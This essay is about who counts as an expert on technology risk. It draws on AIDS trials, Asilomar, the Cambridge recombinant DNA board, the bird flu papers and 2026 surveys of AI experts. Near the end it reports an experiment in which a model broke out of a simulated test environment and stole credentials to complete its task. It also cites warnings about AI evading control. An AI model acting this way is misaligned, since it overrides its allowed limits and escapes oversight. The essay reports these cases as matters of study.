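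This was a scientific problem as well as a moral one. Suppose a drug cuts deaths from 40% to 20%, but 30% of the patients in the comparison group secretly get hold of it. Deaths in that group fall to 34% (0.7 × 40% + 0.3 × 20%). The trial then shows a benefit of 14 percentage points instead of 20, so a rule meant to keep the data clean has led to the drug's effect being underestimated by 30%.

Some specialists already agreed with the activists. In 1983 Alvan Feinstein of Yale had contrasted "fastidious" trials, which use uniform groups of patients to get a clean answer, with "pragmatic" trials, which accept the messiness of ordinary medical practice. The activists took the pragmatic side and won allies among statisticians and ethicists. Researchers began to admit a wider range of patients and let them take other medicines during a trial. Activists gained full votes on the committees that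 oversaw AIDS drug development at the National Institutes of Health, and they helped change the definition of AIDS to include conditions that affect women.

Collins and Evans treat this as a success for interactional expertise, since researchers listened only after the activists had learned the language. That is partly right, but the activists also had power. More than 1,000 people protested at the Food and Drug Administration in 1988, and as many did at the National Institutes of Health in 1990. Researchers needed patients to enrol in trials and follow the rules, and activists could influence whether patients did so. People affected by an AI system that someone else chose to use lack this power, because the system's use doesn't depend on their cooperation.

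The activists' leaders also had unusual advantages. Most were white, middle-class, well-educated men, and the gay communities they came from included doctors and scientists and had experience of political organising. A poorer or more scattered group might know just as much about its own situation and have no influence. It was unclear, too, whom the activists represented. One of them, who later went to medical school, said that she had represented activists rather than people with AIDS.

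As they learned the science and hope of a quick cure faded, several leading activists moved back towards strict trials because they wanted firmer data. Other activists accused them of being seduced by science. Epstein finds little or no evidence that researchers had co-opted them. Their change of mind looks at least as much like learning as like co-optation, since the doubts about existing drugs were real. His study explains how patients gained influence over trials, but it does not measure whether the new trials found good treatments faster.

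### Who sets the question, and who draws the line?

In their replies, *Breaking the Waves in Science Studies* and *Seasick on the Third Wave*, Jasanoff (2003) and Wynne (2003) attacked the split between technical and political phases, arguing that framing a technical question is itself political. Before a specialist can answer, someone has to decide which harms count and what to compare them with. In his subtitle, Wynne attacks "propositionalism", the habit of treating a public issue as a list of factual claims to check, when people may disagree about what the issue is. In *Technologies of Humility*, Jasanoff lists framing first among the things governments should examine when they assess a technology.

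Suppose a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice in 1 conversation in 100,000 and holds 50 million conversations a day. A rule that limits the error rate might allow this, but a rule that limits the number of people exposed might not, since there are 500 such conversations every day. A third rule might compare using the chatbot with what its users would otherwise have done, which for some is not seeing a doctor. Engineers can supply the figures for all three rules, but their skill gives them no special authority to choose which rule to use.

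Collins and Evans had already conceded part of this in 2002. They wrote that specialists may not have been asked questions that match the public's concerns, and may not share the public's view of acceptable risk. But they deny that politics inside science makes political influence on its results legitimate. Scientists studying the brain in nineteenth-century Edinburgh saw features that fitted their own position in local politics, but it would still have been wrong for them to consult the city's politicians about the brain's structure. In *The politics and policy of the Third Wave* (2010), Collins, Weinel and Evans want officials to ask and answer as many technical questions as is reasonable, and to publicise them widely, before making what is always a political decision.

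This addresses the fear that experts would rule, but it leaves open who writes the questions. The critics are right that a political phase held only at the end comes too late, because the choice of question may already have settled the outcome. The remedy is for officials to consult the people affected when drafting the questions as well as when making the decision. But the objection doesn't apply to the answers. If the question is how many dangerous conversations there are each day, whether 500 is the right count doesn't depend on who asked.

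The theory has another gap, which Collins and Evans admit. They explain how to find the experts within a field but say almost nothing about which fields are relevant. They exclude astrology, for example, mainly by appealing to the shared culture of Western science. When a field is new, people often fight about which disciplines are relevant to it.

In 1983 the sociologist Thomas Gieryn named this kind of fight "boundary-work", the effort to draw the line between science and non-science, or expert and layperson, in one's own favour. One of his examples is the Victorian physicist John Tyndall, who stressed that science was practical and factual when his rivals were clergymen, and that it was theoretical and pure when they were engineers and mechanics.

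Epstein reports a more recent case in which the organisers of a 1992 conference on Lyme disease restored several rejected talks because patients' groups demanded it. A member of the programme committee protested that "nonscience doesn't belong at a scientific meeting". He may have been right about those talks, but calling them nonscience doesn't show that he was. Scientists can also bring in outsiders when it suits them. They invited stage magicians to help judge research on the paranormal and the claim that water retains a "memory" of substances once dissolved in it. Collins and Evans suggest that the scientists may have wanted a quick way to dismiss unwelcome claims, or may have sensibly sought people with long experience of trickery.

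Huang placed AI safety inside his own profession when he called it an engineering problem and not a legal one. Critics of the AI employees' letter placed the issue outside the employees' expertise when they said that skill at training models brings no skill in statecraft. Neither claim is false just because it suits the person making it. Testing either claim requires asking which part of the decision the speaker's experience covers.

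### What each group can add on AI

Suppose officials want to know how much a model would help people who try to make a biological weapon. A rough estimate multiplies four numbers:

expected attacks per year = attempts × share who get past the safeguards × share who then get usable instructions × share who succeed in the laboratory

If 200 people a year attempt an attack, 1 in 10 gets past the safeguards, half of those get usable instructions and 1 in 100 of those succeeds in the laboratory, there will be an average of one successful attack every ten years. These figures are invented, but they show how estimating the risk requires different kinds of expertise.

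Model builders know most about the third number. They can run the model thousands of times, and they know how its training shaped its answers and whether they can correct a fault. But they still need biologists to say whether the instructions would work. The third number is a share, currently a half, so raising it to its maximum of one would only double the estimate. If biologists conclude that only 1 person in 1,000 would succeed in the laboratory, the estimate drops to one attack a century, with no change to the model. That judgement takes experience of how often laboratory work fails even when the written method is correct.

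Security specialists can best estimate how many people would get past the safeguards, because they know how attackers probe a system and how they steal what they can't get by persuasion. Estimating the number of attempts is a matter for researchers who study crime and terrorism, because it depends on who would want to try and what deters them. These researchers have few cases to learn from, so a panel should report how uncertain they are.

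The people who build AI also have different kinds of expertise. In Collins's second test, astronomers from the same department as the specialists scored 19, while the specialists scored 27. An engineer who makes training runs cheaper may know little about how safeguards fail, and on Collins and Evans's account the head of a chip company works near the field but is not one of its specialists. They also observe that scientists just outside a specialty often feel more certain about its results than the specialists do, because they hear a simplified version that leaves out the doubts. A panel of eminent computer scientists from other specialties could therefore sound more certain than the people doing the work.

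Knowing how to build a model does not qualify someone to judge effects that depend on what people outside the company do. A builder may correctly predict that a model will draft contracts as well as a junior lawyer, but whether law firms then hire fewer juniors depends on their clients, on insurers and on the courts. Economists and sociologists have at least studied how such changes went before. Collins and Evans class questions of this kind, like those about global warming, as "reflexive historical" science. Such questions concern a unique course of events that people's responses will alter, so Collins and Evans do not expect researchers to settle them in the foreseeable future.

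Users have expertise of their own when a technology is in everyday use. Computer companies already consult their most experienced customers as experts, and Collins and Evans count hackers as similarly expert, though less welcome. A nurse who has checked a chatbot's summaries against several hundred patients' records may know about failures that its builders have never seen, and so may a hobbyist who spends his evenings finding ways around models' safeguards. A person who has used the chatbot twice doesn't have this knowledge, though she has the same political rights as the nurse.

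Experience of harm can be one-sided too. Collins and Evans note that people who live beside a proposed quarry know exactly how it would damage the area but may know nothing of its benefits elsewhere. Someone who was refused a loan by an automated system may be the only person who can see that it got her income wrong, but she cannot tell from her own case how often it makes that mistake, or whether the bank's staff made it more often.

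Appointing one person from each of these groups would not be enough. The Cumbrian farmers and the government's scientists each had something to contribute but failed to combine it. Five groups make ten pairs, and in every pair at least one side has to understand the other. A few people fluent in all five fields, perhaps the panel's chair and staff, could do much of the explaining between groups, but Collins needed years among the physicists to become fluent in one field.

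## How did expert committees and lay boards handle earlier technologies?

Americans have tried using both expert and lay groups to judge earlier technologies. Leading physicists advised on the hydrogen bomb. Biologists assessed the hazards of genetic engineering, and a board of city residents then reviewed them. In 1976, a presidential task force proposed a court to judge scientific facts, but it was never created. A biosecurity panel later reviewed research on bird flu.

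### The hydrogen bomb

After the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, the US Atomic Energy Commission asked its General Advisory Committee whether to begin an all-out effort to build a hydrogen bomb. Buckley, Conant and colleagues (1952), in *A report by the AEC General Advisory Committee*, explain that by law the committee had nine members and advised on "scientific and technical matters". Its members knew the subject unusually well. The chairman, Robert Oppenheimer, had directed the laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs, and Enrico Fermi had led the team that built the first nuclear reactor.

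Eight of the nine members of the General Advisory Committee met on 29 and 30 October 1949 and heard from diplomats, military commanders and an intelligence official. Their report (General Advisory Committee, 1949) separated technical judgments from advice. The members agreed that only building and exploding a hydrogen bomb could show whether a design worked, and that a concerted effort had "a better than even chance" of producing one within five years. They also agreed that it would be wrong to commit to an all-out effort at that moment.

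The committee members disagreed about how firmly to renounce the weapon. Six wanted an unqualified commitment not to develop it. Fermi and Isidor Rabi wanted the commitment to depend on how the Soviet government answered a proposal that it renounce the weapon too. Each group signed a statement of its reasons, and the committee attached both statements to its report but did not make them part of it.

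President Harry Truman overruled the committee on 31 January 1950. The United States tested a hydrogen bomb in November 1952, using a design that Edward Teller and Stanislaw Ulam had worked out only in 1951, and the Soviet Union tested a comparable one in 1955. So the committee's technical forecast holds up well. Its advice is harder to judge, because it rested largely on claims outside physics. The majority argued, for example, that an American programme would not deter a Soviet one, and that the existing stock of atomic bombs would be an adequate response to an attack. Truman could accept all the physics and still reject both claims. No one can test whether a pledge would have prevented the arms race.

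The signed statements were a good way to record disagreement, but they left out the view of the ninth member, Glenn Seaborg, who was in Europe. He had written to Oppenheimer beforehand that he could not conclude that the country should hold back, yet Oppenheimer's covering letter mentioned only Seaborg's absence.

The advice later contributed to Oppenheimer losing his security clearance. At a security hearing in 1954, the government's lawyer questioned him about how unanimous the committee had been. In the exchange printed in Time's *The Oppenheimer Case*, Oppenheimer also had to admit that the majority had opposed the whole programme, not just a crash effort. Advisers who see this happen to a colleague have a reason to tell officials what they want to hear.

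### The biologists at Asilomar

In June 1973, biologists at a conference in New Hampshire learned that they could join DNA from very different organisms, a technique called recombinant DNA. They asked the National Academy of Sciences to look into the hazards. Fredrickson (1991) recounts what followed in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, but he was not a neutral historian, having headed the National Institutes of Health (NIH) when it issued the federal rules.

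Paul Berg of Stanford University led a committee of seven that met for one day in April 1974. That July it asked scientists worldwide to postpone two types of experiment. One type would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would splice in DNA from viruses that infect animals, including some that cause cancer.

This pause lasted about seven months, until some 150 molecular biologists met at the Asilomar conference centre in California from 24 to 27 February 1975. Berg chose the guests, who included the leading experts on splicing DNA, but many of them knew much less about disease. When one panel proposed strict rules, Ephraim Anderson, a British specialist in intestinal infections, asked its members to raise their hands if they had handled organisms that could cause epidemics. They admitted rather sheepishly that they had too little experience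 of this. In Collins and Evans's terms, they had contributory expertise in splicing DNA but much less in its hazards.

Nobody at Asilomar represented the public. Science for the People, a group of left-wing scientists, sent an open letter asking the biologists to extend the pause until the public could take part, but the participants never formally discussed it. *The Insights of Radical Science in the CRISPR Gene-Editing Era* (Botelho, 2019) observes that sociologists of science have long criticised Asilomar as insular.

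On the third evening, lawyers described how courts might hold the scientists liable for accidents, and one suggested that the secretary of labor might gain authority over their research. In Fredrickson's account, this made the scientists more determined to unite and show that they could finish what they had begun. Their agreement the next day is therefore weaker evidence about the hazards than it looks, because they would have had this motive whether or not the proposed safeguards were right.

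The organisers wrote a statement overnight and presented it on the last morning. Berg asked for a show of hands as the lunch bell rang. Stanley Cohen, one of the inventors of the technique, objected that he could not support something without seeing its wording. An observer counted about four hands against, though Fredrickson names five opponents.

One dissenter on a small panel had more influence than these opponents had in the hall. Andrew Lewis, a virologist at NIH, was the only member of the panel on animal viruses who refused to sign its report, which he found too lenient. He wrote a one-page minority report asking researchers to wait until they had safer organisms to carry the viral DNA. A day later the panel unanimously issued a revised report endorsing such organisms as well as secure laboratories.

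A new NIH advisory committee adopted the conference's statement as interim rules the day after the meeting ended. NIH issued its full guidelines on 23 June 1976, three years after the first warning. For each type of experiment, the guidelines set a level of laboratory security, from P1 to P4, and a limit on how likely the host organism could be to survive outside the laboratory. NIH could enforce these rules on the scientists it funded, but not on private companies.

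Fifteen years later, none of the hazards the biologists debated had appeared. Fredrickson considers it unfair to judge the conference by that, since the participants could not have known. But they already had some relevant evidence. Anderson and a colleague presented experiments suggesting that the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli* was unlikely to pass genes to other gut bacteria. One panel had also worked out how unlikely this strain was to become a dangerous germ, but the debate moved too fast for people to take that in. Scientists at another conference dismissed the danger in 1977, and NIH did not substantially relax its rules until the end of 1978. Some laboratories might have avoided years of needless precautions if the evidence had been studied for a few more weeks in 1975.

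### The residents of Cambridge

On the day NIH released its guidelines, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, held a hearing on Harvard's plan to build a P3 laboratory. The mayor, Alfred Vellucci, told the scientists not to use "the alphabet", meaning abbreviations, because most people in the room, including him, were laypeople who would not understand them. MIT's *Hypothetical Risk* (1976), a transcript of the hearing, contains the exchange.

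On 7 July the council voted 5 to 4 for a three-month moratorium, which it later extended by three months. According to Science for the People's *Current Opinion*, the moratorium covered only experiments that needed P3 or P4 security, and the city's instructions to its review board also refer to P3 work. Some histories, however, describe it as a ban on all recombinant DNA work.

In a letter for the City of Cambridge (1976), the city manager, James Sullivan, explained how he had chosen that board. He appointed residents "from different walks of life" and allowed them to hire scientific consultants. He had rejected a mixture of supporters, opponents and neutral citizens because the two camps would spend their time trying to win over the neutrals. He had also rejected a board of scientists because, he wrote, scientists had started the dispute and it would be extremely difficult to find knowledgeable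 ones without preconceived views.

This board, often described as a lay jury, was only partly lay. Sullivan's list included a structural engineer and a former mayor, but also a public health nurse and a physician certified in infectious diseases. The physician probably knew more about infections than most of the biologists at Asilomar. Another member, the sociologist Sheldon Krimsky, was sympathetic to Science for the People. According to Cambridge Day, no member had experience in biological research.

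The board met twice a week for four months and heard both sides. It took 75 hours of testimony from at least 35 people and then deliberated for 25 hours, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Testing 'God's Law'*. The members did not try to settle the ethics of genetic engineering, which they considered outside their task. But in their report, quoted in *Asilomar Goes Underground* (Scheffler, 2025), they objected to leaving the balance of risks and benefits to "the inner circles of the scientific establishment". They agreed unanimously that the research could go ahead under stricter conditions than NIH required.

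The City of Cambridge's *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant DNA Molecule Technology* (1977) dates the board's report to 21 December 1976, four and a half months after its appointment. The council voted 9 to 0 on 7 February 1977 to make the recommendations law. Under the ordinance, P3 experiments had to use specially weakened organisms, and laboratories had to check whether these were surviving in their workers' intestines. The council banned anything more hazardous. It also created a permanent city committee that could inspect laboratories, and set a fine of $200 a day for violations.

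People who had fought over the research accepted the result. *DNA Is Here to Stay*, in The Harvard Crimson, reports that Vellucci voted for the ordinance, though he had wanted a ban. In *DNA, Eventually*, George Wald, a Harvard biologist who still opposed the work, praised the board's judgement to Dalton. But David Baltimore, one of the organisers of Asilomar, complained to his university that the city forbade experiments that NIH allowed. The Harvard chemist Walter Gilbert feared delays and took important cloning experiments to a military laboratory in England.

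If the hazards were as slight as biologists soon concluded, the extra safeguards prevented little harm. Scheffler argues that they still helped by giving companies rules they could rely on. When the biotechnology firm Biogen looked for an American site in 1980, one of its executives preferred Cambridge, despite its stricter rules, because the dispute there was over and it was still unclear what the surrounding towns would do. A rival, the Genetics Institute, first tried Somerville, which had no rules, but gave up when residents objected and later settled in Cambridge. By 2024 ninety communities in Greater Boston had passed their own rules, and the area had the densest cluster of biotechnology companies in the world.

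The rules may have done little to create that cluster. Biogen also wanted to be near Harvard and MIT, and biotechnology grew quickly in California, where firms looked for towns that would not interfere with them. It is safer to conclude only that strict rules did not drive the industry away. The city also did not always enforce them. In 1978 the council accidentally repealed the ordinance, and the mistake was discovered only when Biogen wrote to ask about the rules. The company then helped the city write new ones.

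### The court that never opened

In 1967 Arthur Kantrowitz, a physicist who ran an industrial research laboratory, proposed settling disputes among scientists through an institution that would rule on the facts and leave policy to others. A presidential task force developed the idea in 1976 as the "science court". *Proposed "Science Court"* (Martin, 1977) describes hearings in which scientists would argue each side before judges who had scientific training but were not involved in the field.

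In the Cambridge dispute, the procedure would have worked roughly like this. An advocate for the research might submit the statement that the laboratory strain of *E. coli* cannot live for more than a few days in the human gut. The judges would agree to consider this as a claim of fact, but would strike out a statement that the risk was acceptable. If the opposing advocate agreed with the claim about the strain, the court would publish it as common ground. If not, the two sides would present evidence and cross-examine each other in public, while a referee enforced the rules. The judges would then give their opinion on the claim, or declare that nobody yet knew enough and suggest an experiment. They would not advise the city on whether to allow the laboratory.

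The plan is attractive because it would have forced each side to state its claims exactly, which might have narrowed the dispute before any hearing began. Cross-examination would also have shown outsiders how well each scientist answered objections, which is one of Goldman's signs of expertise.

Critics replied that advocates, who try to win, would have a reason to hide weaknesses in their case that a good scientist would volunteer. Others doubted that judges could separate facts from values. The judges could remove the word "acceptable" from a statement, but somebody would still have to decide whether the court should hear about the survival of bacteria or the accident record of Harvard's laboratories, and that choice could favour one side. Critics also worried that officials and the public would treat a provisional opinion as final because it came from a court.

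The choice of judges was a weakness too. Kantrowitz wanted scientists from neighbouring fields because they would have no stake in the outcome. But scientists may know little about a specialty next to their own, as the astronomers in Collins's test did. Such judges would have been more independent than the specialists but would have had to learn much of the subject during the hearing.

No government ever ran a full trial of the court. The task force worked under President Gerald Ford, who lost the November 1976 election, and later administrations did not carry out the experiment. The design also gave people little reason to take part. A company that profits while the facts remain in doubt gains nothing by submitting to a ruling. Protesters who object to a laboratory's location also have little use for a court that rules only on questions about bacteria. Cambridge used some of the same methods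 that year, including hearings for both sides and judges from outside the field. But its board advised a council that could close laboratories, so both sides had good reason to take part.

### The bird flu papers

In October 2011 two research teams submitted papers on how they had altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it spread through the air between ferrets, which scientists use as stand-ins for people. The US government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) whether journals should publish them. In December the board advised withholding key details, in case someone used them to make and release a dangerous virus. The board judged this danger greater than the benefits of the research, according to *The NSABB Recommendations* (2012).

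The board reconsidered on 29 and 30 March 2012. By then the authors had clarified their findings and presented further data at a World Health Organization meeting, and both teams had revised their papers. Board members questioned the authors, heard from flu specialists, public health officials and journal editors, and received a classified briefing. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) reports that all voting members supported publishing the paper by Yoshihiro Kawaoka's team in full. On the paper by Ron Fouchier's team, they voted 12 to 6 to publish the data, methods and conclusions after some corrections.

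The board's majority thought the paper would not enable anyone to misuse the research in the near term, while the minority thought it would enable misuse "immediately and directly". They also disagreed about how soon the findings would help health officials watch for new strains. The board published both sets of reasons, so an official could see that the two sides disagreed mainly about what the paper made possible, and could ask for more evidence about that.

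The board had new information and different manuscripts when it reversed its advice, so it would be unfair to take the reversal as a sign that the advice was worth little. But some of its reasons were practical. The majority feared that withholding the details would damage international cooperation on flu. The December advice had also relied on giving sensitive results only to the people who needed them, and there was still no workable way to do that.

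The board was not fully independent either. It advised NIH, which had paid for both studies, and its recommendations went first to the NIH director and the health secretary, according to CIDRAP's *Major players weigh implications of NSABB H5N1 reversal*. Because the members relied partly on secret information, outsiders could not check all their reasoning. The government followed the advice, and both papers had been published by the end of June 2012.

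No one is publicly known to have used either paper to cause harm, but that is very weak evidence about who was right. If publication added a 1 in 1,000 chance of misuse each year, there would still be a 98.6% chance of no misuse in the next fourteen years (0.999^14). The absence of recombinant DNA accidents is much stronger evidence, because thousands of laboratories have used the technique for decades.

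NSABB itself thought the review had come too late. Its members wanted institutions to identify such risks early in a project, because researchers have already done the dangerous work by the time a manuscript is ready.

### Comparing the cases

| Case | Who judged | Time taken | Disagreement | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hydrogen bomb | Eight scientists and engineers | Two days | Signed statements by six and two members | The president overruled them |
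| Asilomar | About 150 molecular biologists | Three and a half days, after a seven-month pause | Four or five votes against | Interim federal rules the next day |
| Cambridge | A board of city residents | Four and a half months | None in the final vote | City law, passed 9 to 0 |
| Science court | Scientists from neighbouring fields (planned) | Never sat | Opinions on each disputed statement (planned) | None |
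| Bird flu | Biosecurity board with 18 voting members | Five to six months, including the reversal | 12 to 6 on one paper, with both sides' reasons | The government followed the advice |

Two of these expert committees finished within a week, but a quick decision did not always end the argument. After Asilomar, opponents sued to stop the research, and Congress and local councils drafted bills. Fredrickson says the struggle lasted about five years. Cambridge took much longer to decide, but the main dispute there had ended by the time the council voted.

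None of the groups combined deep knowledge with complete independence. The biologists at Asilomar were deciding whether they could go back to their own experiments. Most of the Cambridge residents had no stake in the research, but they depended on scientists to explain the risks and started from rules that scientists had written. This division of labour worked because the residents could question experts on both sides. It would work less well in a field where a few companies hold most of the evidence.

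The committees on the hydrogen bomb and bird flu gave officials the most useful record of disagreement because they wrote down both sides' reasons, though only the hydrogen bomb advisers signed theirs. Asilomar used a show of hands, so NIH learned only that a few people objected. The Cambridge board's unanimity made its verdict easier to accept, but a board that expects to be unanimous may also persuade its doubters to keep quiet.

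It is less clear why people accepted the Cambridge decision. The long public hearings may have persuaded them that it was fair. They may also have accepted it because it let the scientists do their research and gave their opponents inspections. A board that followed the same procedure but banned the research might have met much more resistance.

Four well-known cases cannot show how often either kind of body succeeds. Historians remember them because they were dramatic, and all are American. Drug regulators have made far more decisions, which allows better comparisons between fast and slow reviews.

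Asilomar is an especially doubtful model for pausing work on AI. In 1974 recombinant DNA was a small academic field with no products to sell, and its leaders could fit into the chapel where they held their final vote. NIH funded much of their research, so it could turn their agreement into rules. This control weakened once companies took up the technique, and Scheffler reports that commercial work soon made up at least 95% of the technique's use. Frontier AI developers already have customers, investors and foreign rivals.

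In that respect they are closer to the governments that raced to build the hydrogen bomb. Fermi and Rabi believed that a pledge could work even without inspectors, because instruments would probably detect another country's test. Companies can train an AI model without producing a signal that instruments abroad could detect, although a large data centre would be hard to hide.

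## How far do AI experts agree about the risks?

AI has too many researchers to gather in one hall, as the biologists did at Asilomar, so surveys are the only way to measure how far they agree. Estimates of the chance of a catastrophe ranged from below 0.1% to above 20% across three large surveys published in 2026. The organisers sampled different people and asked about different things.

### Who answered

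In a Delphi study, experts answer the same questions several times without meeting. After each round, the organisers show everyone the spread of answers and the anonymous reasons behind them, and the experts can then revise their answers. Anonymity reduces the pressure to agree with famous colleagues, and the reasons show when experts disagree only because they read a question differently. However, answers after the first round are no longer independent.

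Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, ran three rounds between September and November 2025 with 272 experts from 37 countries. To qualify, experts needed either two years in a relevant job, such as at an AI laboratory or a policy institute, or three substantial contributions to research on AI governance and risk. Some had volunteered through a public form. Europeans and North Americans made up 79% of the panel, and only nine members worked at frontier AI companies.

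AI Impacts, a research project that has surveyed the field since 2016, invites people who have published in leading machine-learning journals and conferences, whether or not they have worked on risk. It collected answers for its fourth survey, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, in December 2024 but did not publish them until September 2026. The Hungarian news site Portfolio reports in *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) that AI Impacts sent 19,874 invitations and that about 10% of the recipients replied.

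A response rate that low leaves a lot of room for error. 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to the worst outcomes, but if only 30% of the people who ignored the invitation would have said the same, the true share would be about 32%. AI Impacts also thinks it reached too few researchers at frontier companies, because those companies now publish less. So neither survey is good evidence of what the builders of the most capable models believe, which will matter to anyone who thinks only builders can judge the risks.

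The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and people from industry. It also asks the same questions of members of the public and "superforecasters", who have a record of accurate predictions on other subjects.

### How likely is a catastrophe?

The Delphi experts considered 24 risks, but each rated only those she knew about, so between 34 and 163 people judged each one. An expert divided 100 points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. Catastrophic meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or the collapse of democracy worldwide. The experts did this once on the assumption that nobody takes new precautions, and again on the assumption that governments and companies take cost-effective ones. These were the five risks with the highest average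 severity:

| Risk | Average severity (1 to 5) | Chance of catastrophe by 2030, no new precautions | Chance with precautions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities of AI models | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% |
| Races between companies or states | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% |
| Concentration of power | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 5% to 10% |

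The severity scores are so close that the order within this group means little. Without new precautions, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe. These chances can't be added together, because the combined chance depends on how the risks are linked. At 10% each, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85% if the 18 risks were independent, but only 10% if a single event would cause all of them. Saeri and colleagues expect the risks to be linked, but did not ask about the combined chance.

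The averages also make the panel look more united than it was. For dangerous capabilities, the 95% confidence interval of 17% to 26% describes the uncertainty about the average, not the spread of opinion. With between 34 and 163 people answering, an interval of that width implies a standard deviation (roughly, how far a typical answer lies from the average) of between 14 and 31 percentage points. Saeri and colleagues report that the experts disagreed sharply about how likely catastrophe was, especially for risks without historical cases, such as AI systems that pursue the wrong goals.

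AI Impacts asked about human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, a worse outcome than the Delphi study's catastrophe. The median respondent put the chance at 10%, up from 5% in 2023. According to Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, a quarter of respondents said 1% or less, and a quarter said 25% or more. He concludes that the field "can't agree on anything", which is fair for this question but not for some others in the same survey.

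For its panel, the Forecasting Research Institute defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of the world's population within five years. It asked how likely AI was to cause one under different assumptions about progress. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives these medians for the experts:

| Progress in AI up to 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
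|---|---|---|---|
| Slow: AI is a capable assistant | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid: AI matches or beats the best humans | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The definition accounts for much of the gap between these figures and the Delphi study's, since 10% of humanity is about 800 million people. But the institute also asked about much smaller harms, and its experts still seem less worried. They gave a 62% chance that by 2050 AI would cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage, and a one in four chance that such an event, if it happens, would come by 2031. Multiplying the two gives roughly a 15% chance by 2031. The Delphi experts gave a higher chance, 21.5%, of a catastrophe from dangerous capabilities alone, even though their threshold for deaths was a million and their threshold for damage was the same.

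Some of that gap comes from differences in method. Saeri and colleagues counted damage to democracy and privacy as well as deaths and money, and they report averages where the institute reports medians. A few very high answers can pull an average far above the median, as in the AI Impacts survey, where the average was 18% and the median 10%. The rest of the gap probably comes from who was surveyed. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that people who volunteer for a study of AI risk may worry more than their peers, and that their experts rated only the dangers they specialise in. They also cite earlier research in which subject experts considered extreme outcomes much more likely than superforecasters did.

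An official can't tell from this which group to believe. People who study a danger may fear it because of what they learned, or they may have chosen to study it because they were already afraid. An official could separate the two explanations by surveying the same people before and after they start working on AI risk, but these surveys compare different people at one time.

### How have the forecasts turned out?

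Most of these predictions cannot be tested for years, but one about AI time horizons soon can be. An AI system's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that it completes at a stated success rate. The research organisation METR measures it on software tasks. When the Forecasting Research Institute opened a survey on 20 April 2026, the longest horizon at an 80% success rate was 1.5 hours. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the median member of the public 3.

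On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published a result of 3 hours 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. More than four-fifths of the rise experts expected by December had happened in 18 days. The public's median forecast was already too low, and the experts' median can be right only if the record rises by no more than about 18 minutes in the rest of 2026. The result covers one model on one benchmark, but the experts were clearly too cautious about the speed of progress.

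Experts' longer-range forecasts have also moved earlier. AI Impacts asks experts when machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. Portfolio reports that respondents gave this an even chance of happening by 2061 in the 2016 survey, 2059 in 2022, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in the latest one. If an event has not yet happened, the passing of time alone should push its predicted date slightly later. This date instead moved 19 years earlier, which suggests that earlier respondents underestimated progress. However, the sample changed between surveys, so the shift does not show that individuals changed their minds.

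An expert who underestimates how quickly AI's time horizons will grow might still overestimate the chance of catastrophe, because defences and laws change too. The Delphi panel's forecasts can be tested when their five-year period ends in September 2030. The panel's averages imply that, by then, the expected number of the 24 risks to have led to a catastrophe is at least 2.5 if nobody takes new precautions, and at least 1.5 if people do. These totals hold whether or not the risks are linked, although one event could count under several risks. If no catastrophe has happened by then, that will be evidence against the panel's estimates, but weaker evidence if the risks tend to occur together.

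### What the researchers disagree about

Some of the best-known people in this debate differ little about today's models. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that he saw a greater than 10% chance of AI killing all humans within a decade. Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’* notes that his view was personal and concerned future systems, and that he considered the risk from current ones low. People still interpret the same facts differently. In one of Anthropic's experiments, a model broke out of a simulated test environment and stole credentials to complete its task. A worried researcher sees this as an early sign of what stronger models will do, while a sceptic can point out that the experimenters had trained the model in a setting where it could be rewarded for cheating.

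Experts disagree more about forecasts. Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Geoffrey Hinton for their work on the methods behind modern AI. Bengio told Canada's House of Commons in March that models able to evade human control were "on the horizon", according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026). LeCun has argued for years that language models, however large, understand too little of the physical world to reach human-level intelligence, and that engineers can build safety into whatever replaces them. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to change the world over decades, as electricity did, because organisations are slow to rebuild their work around a new technology. That would leave time to find and fix dangers.

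The institute's figures suggest that agreeing on the pace of progress would bring experts' estimates of the risk only a little closer together. An expert who accepts its medians should put the risk by 2100 at 4% if they see a 25% chance of rapid progress, and at 8% if they see a 75% chance. The middle half of the machine-learning authors' estimates ran from 1% to 25%. They were answering a different question, but the contrast suggests that experts disagree more about what very capable AI would do, and whether people could stop it, than about when it will arrive.

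Experts disagree, for example, about the risk of AI causing a biological attack. In Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project said that a superintelligent system could trick a person into making and releasing a virus. Eric Xing, who has doctorates in microbiology and computer science, replied in the same article that the attempt would probably fail because the temperature, sequence and environment all have to be right. They could disagree about this even if they expected superintelligence on the same date.

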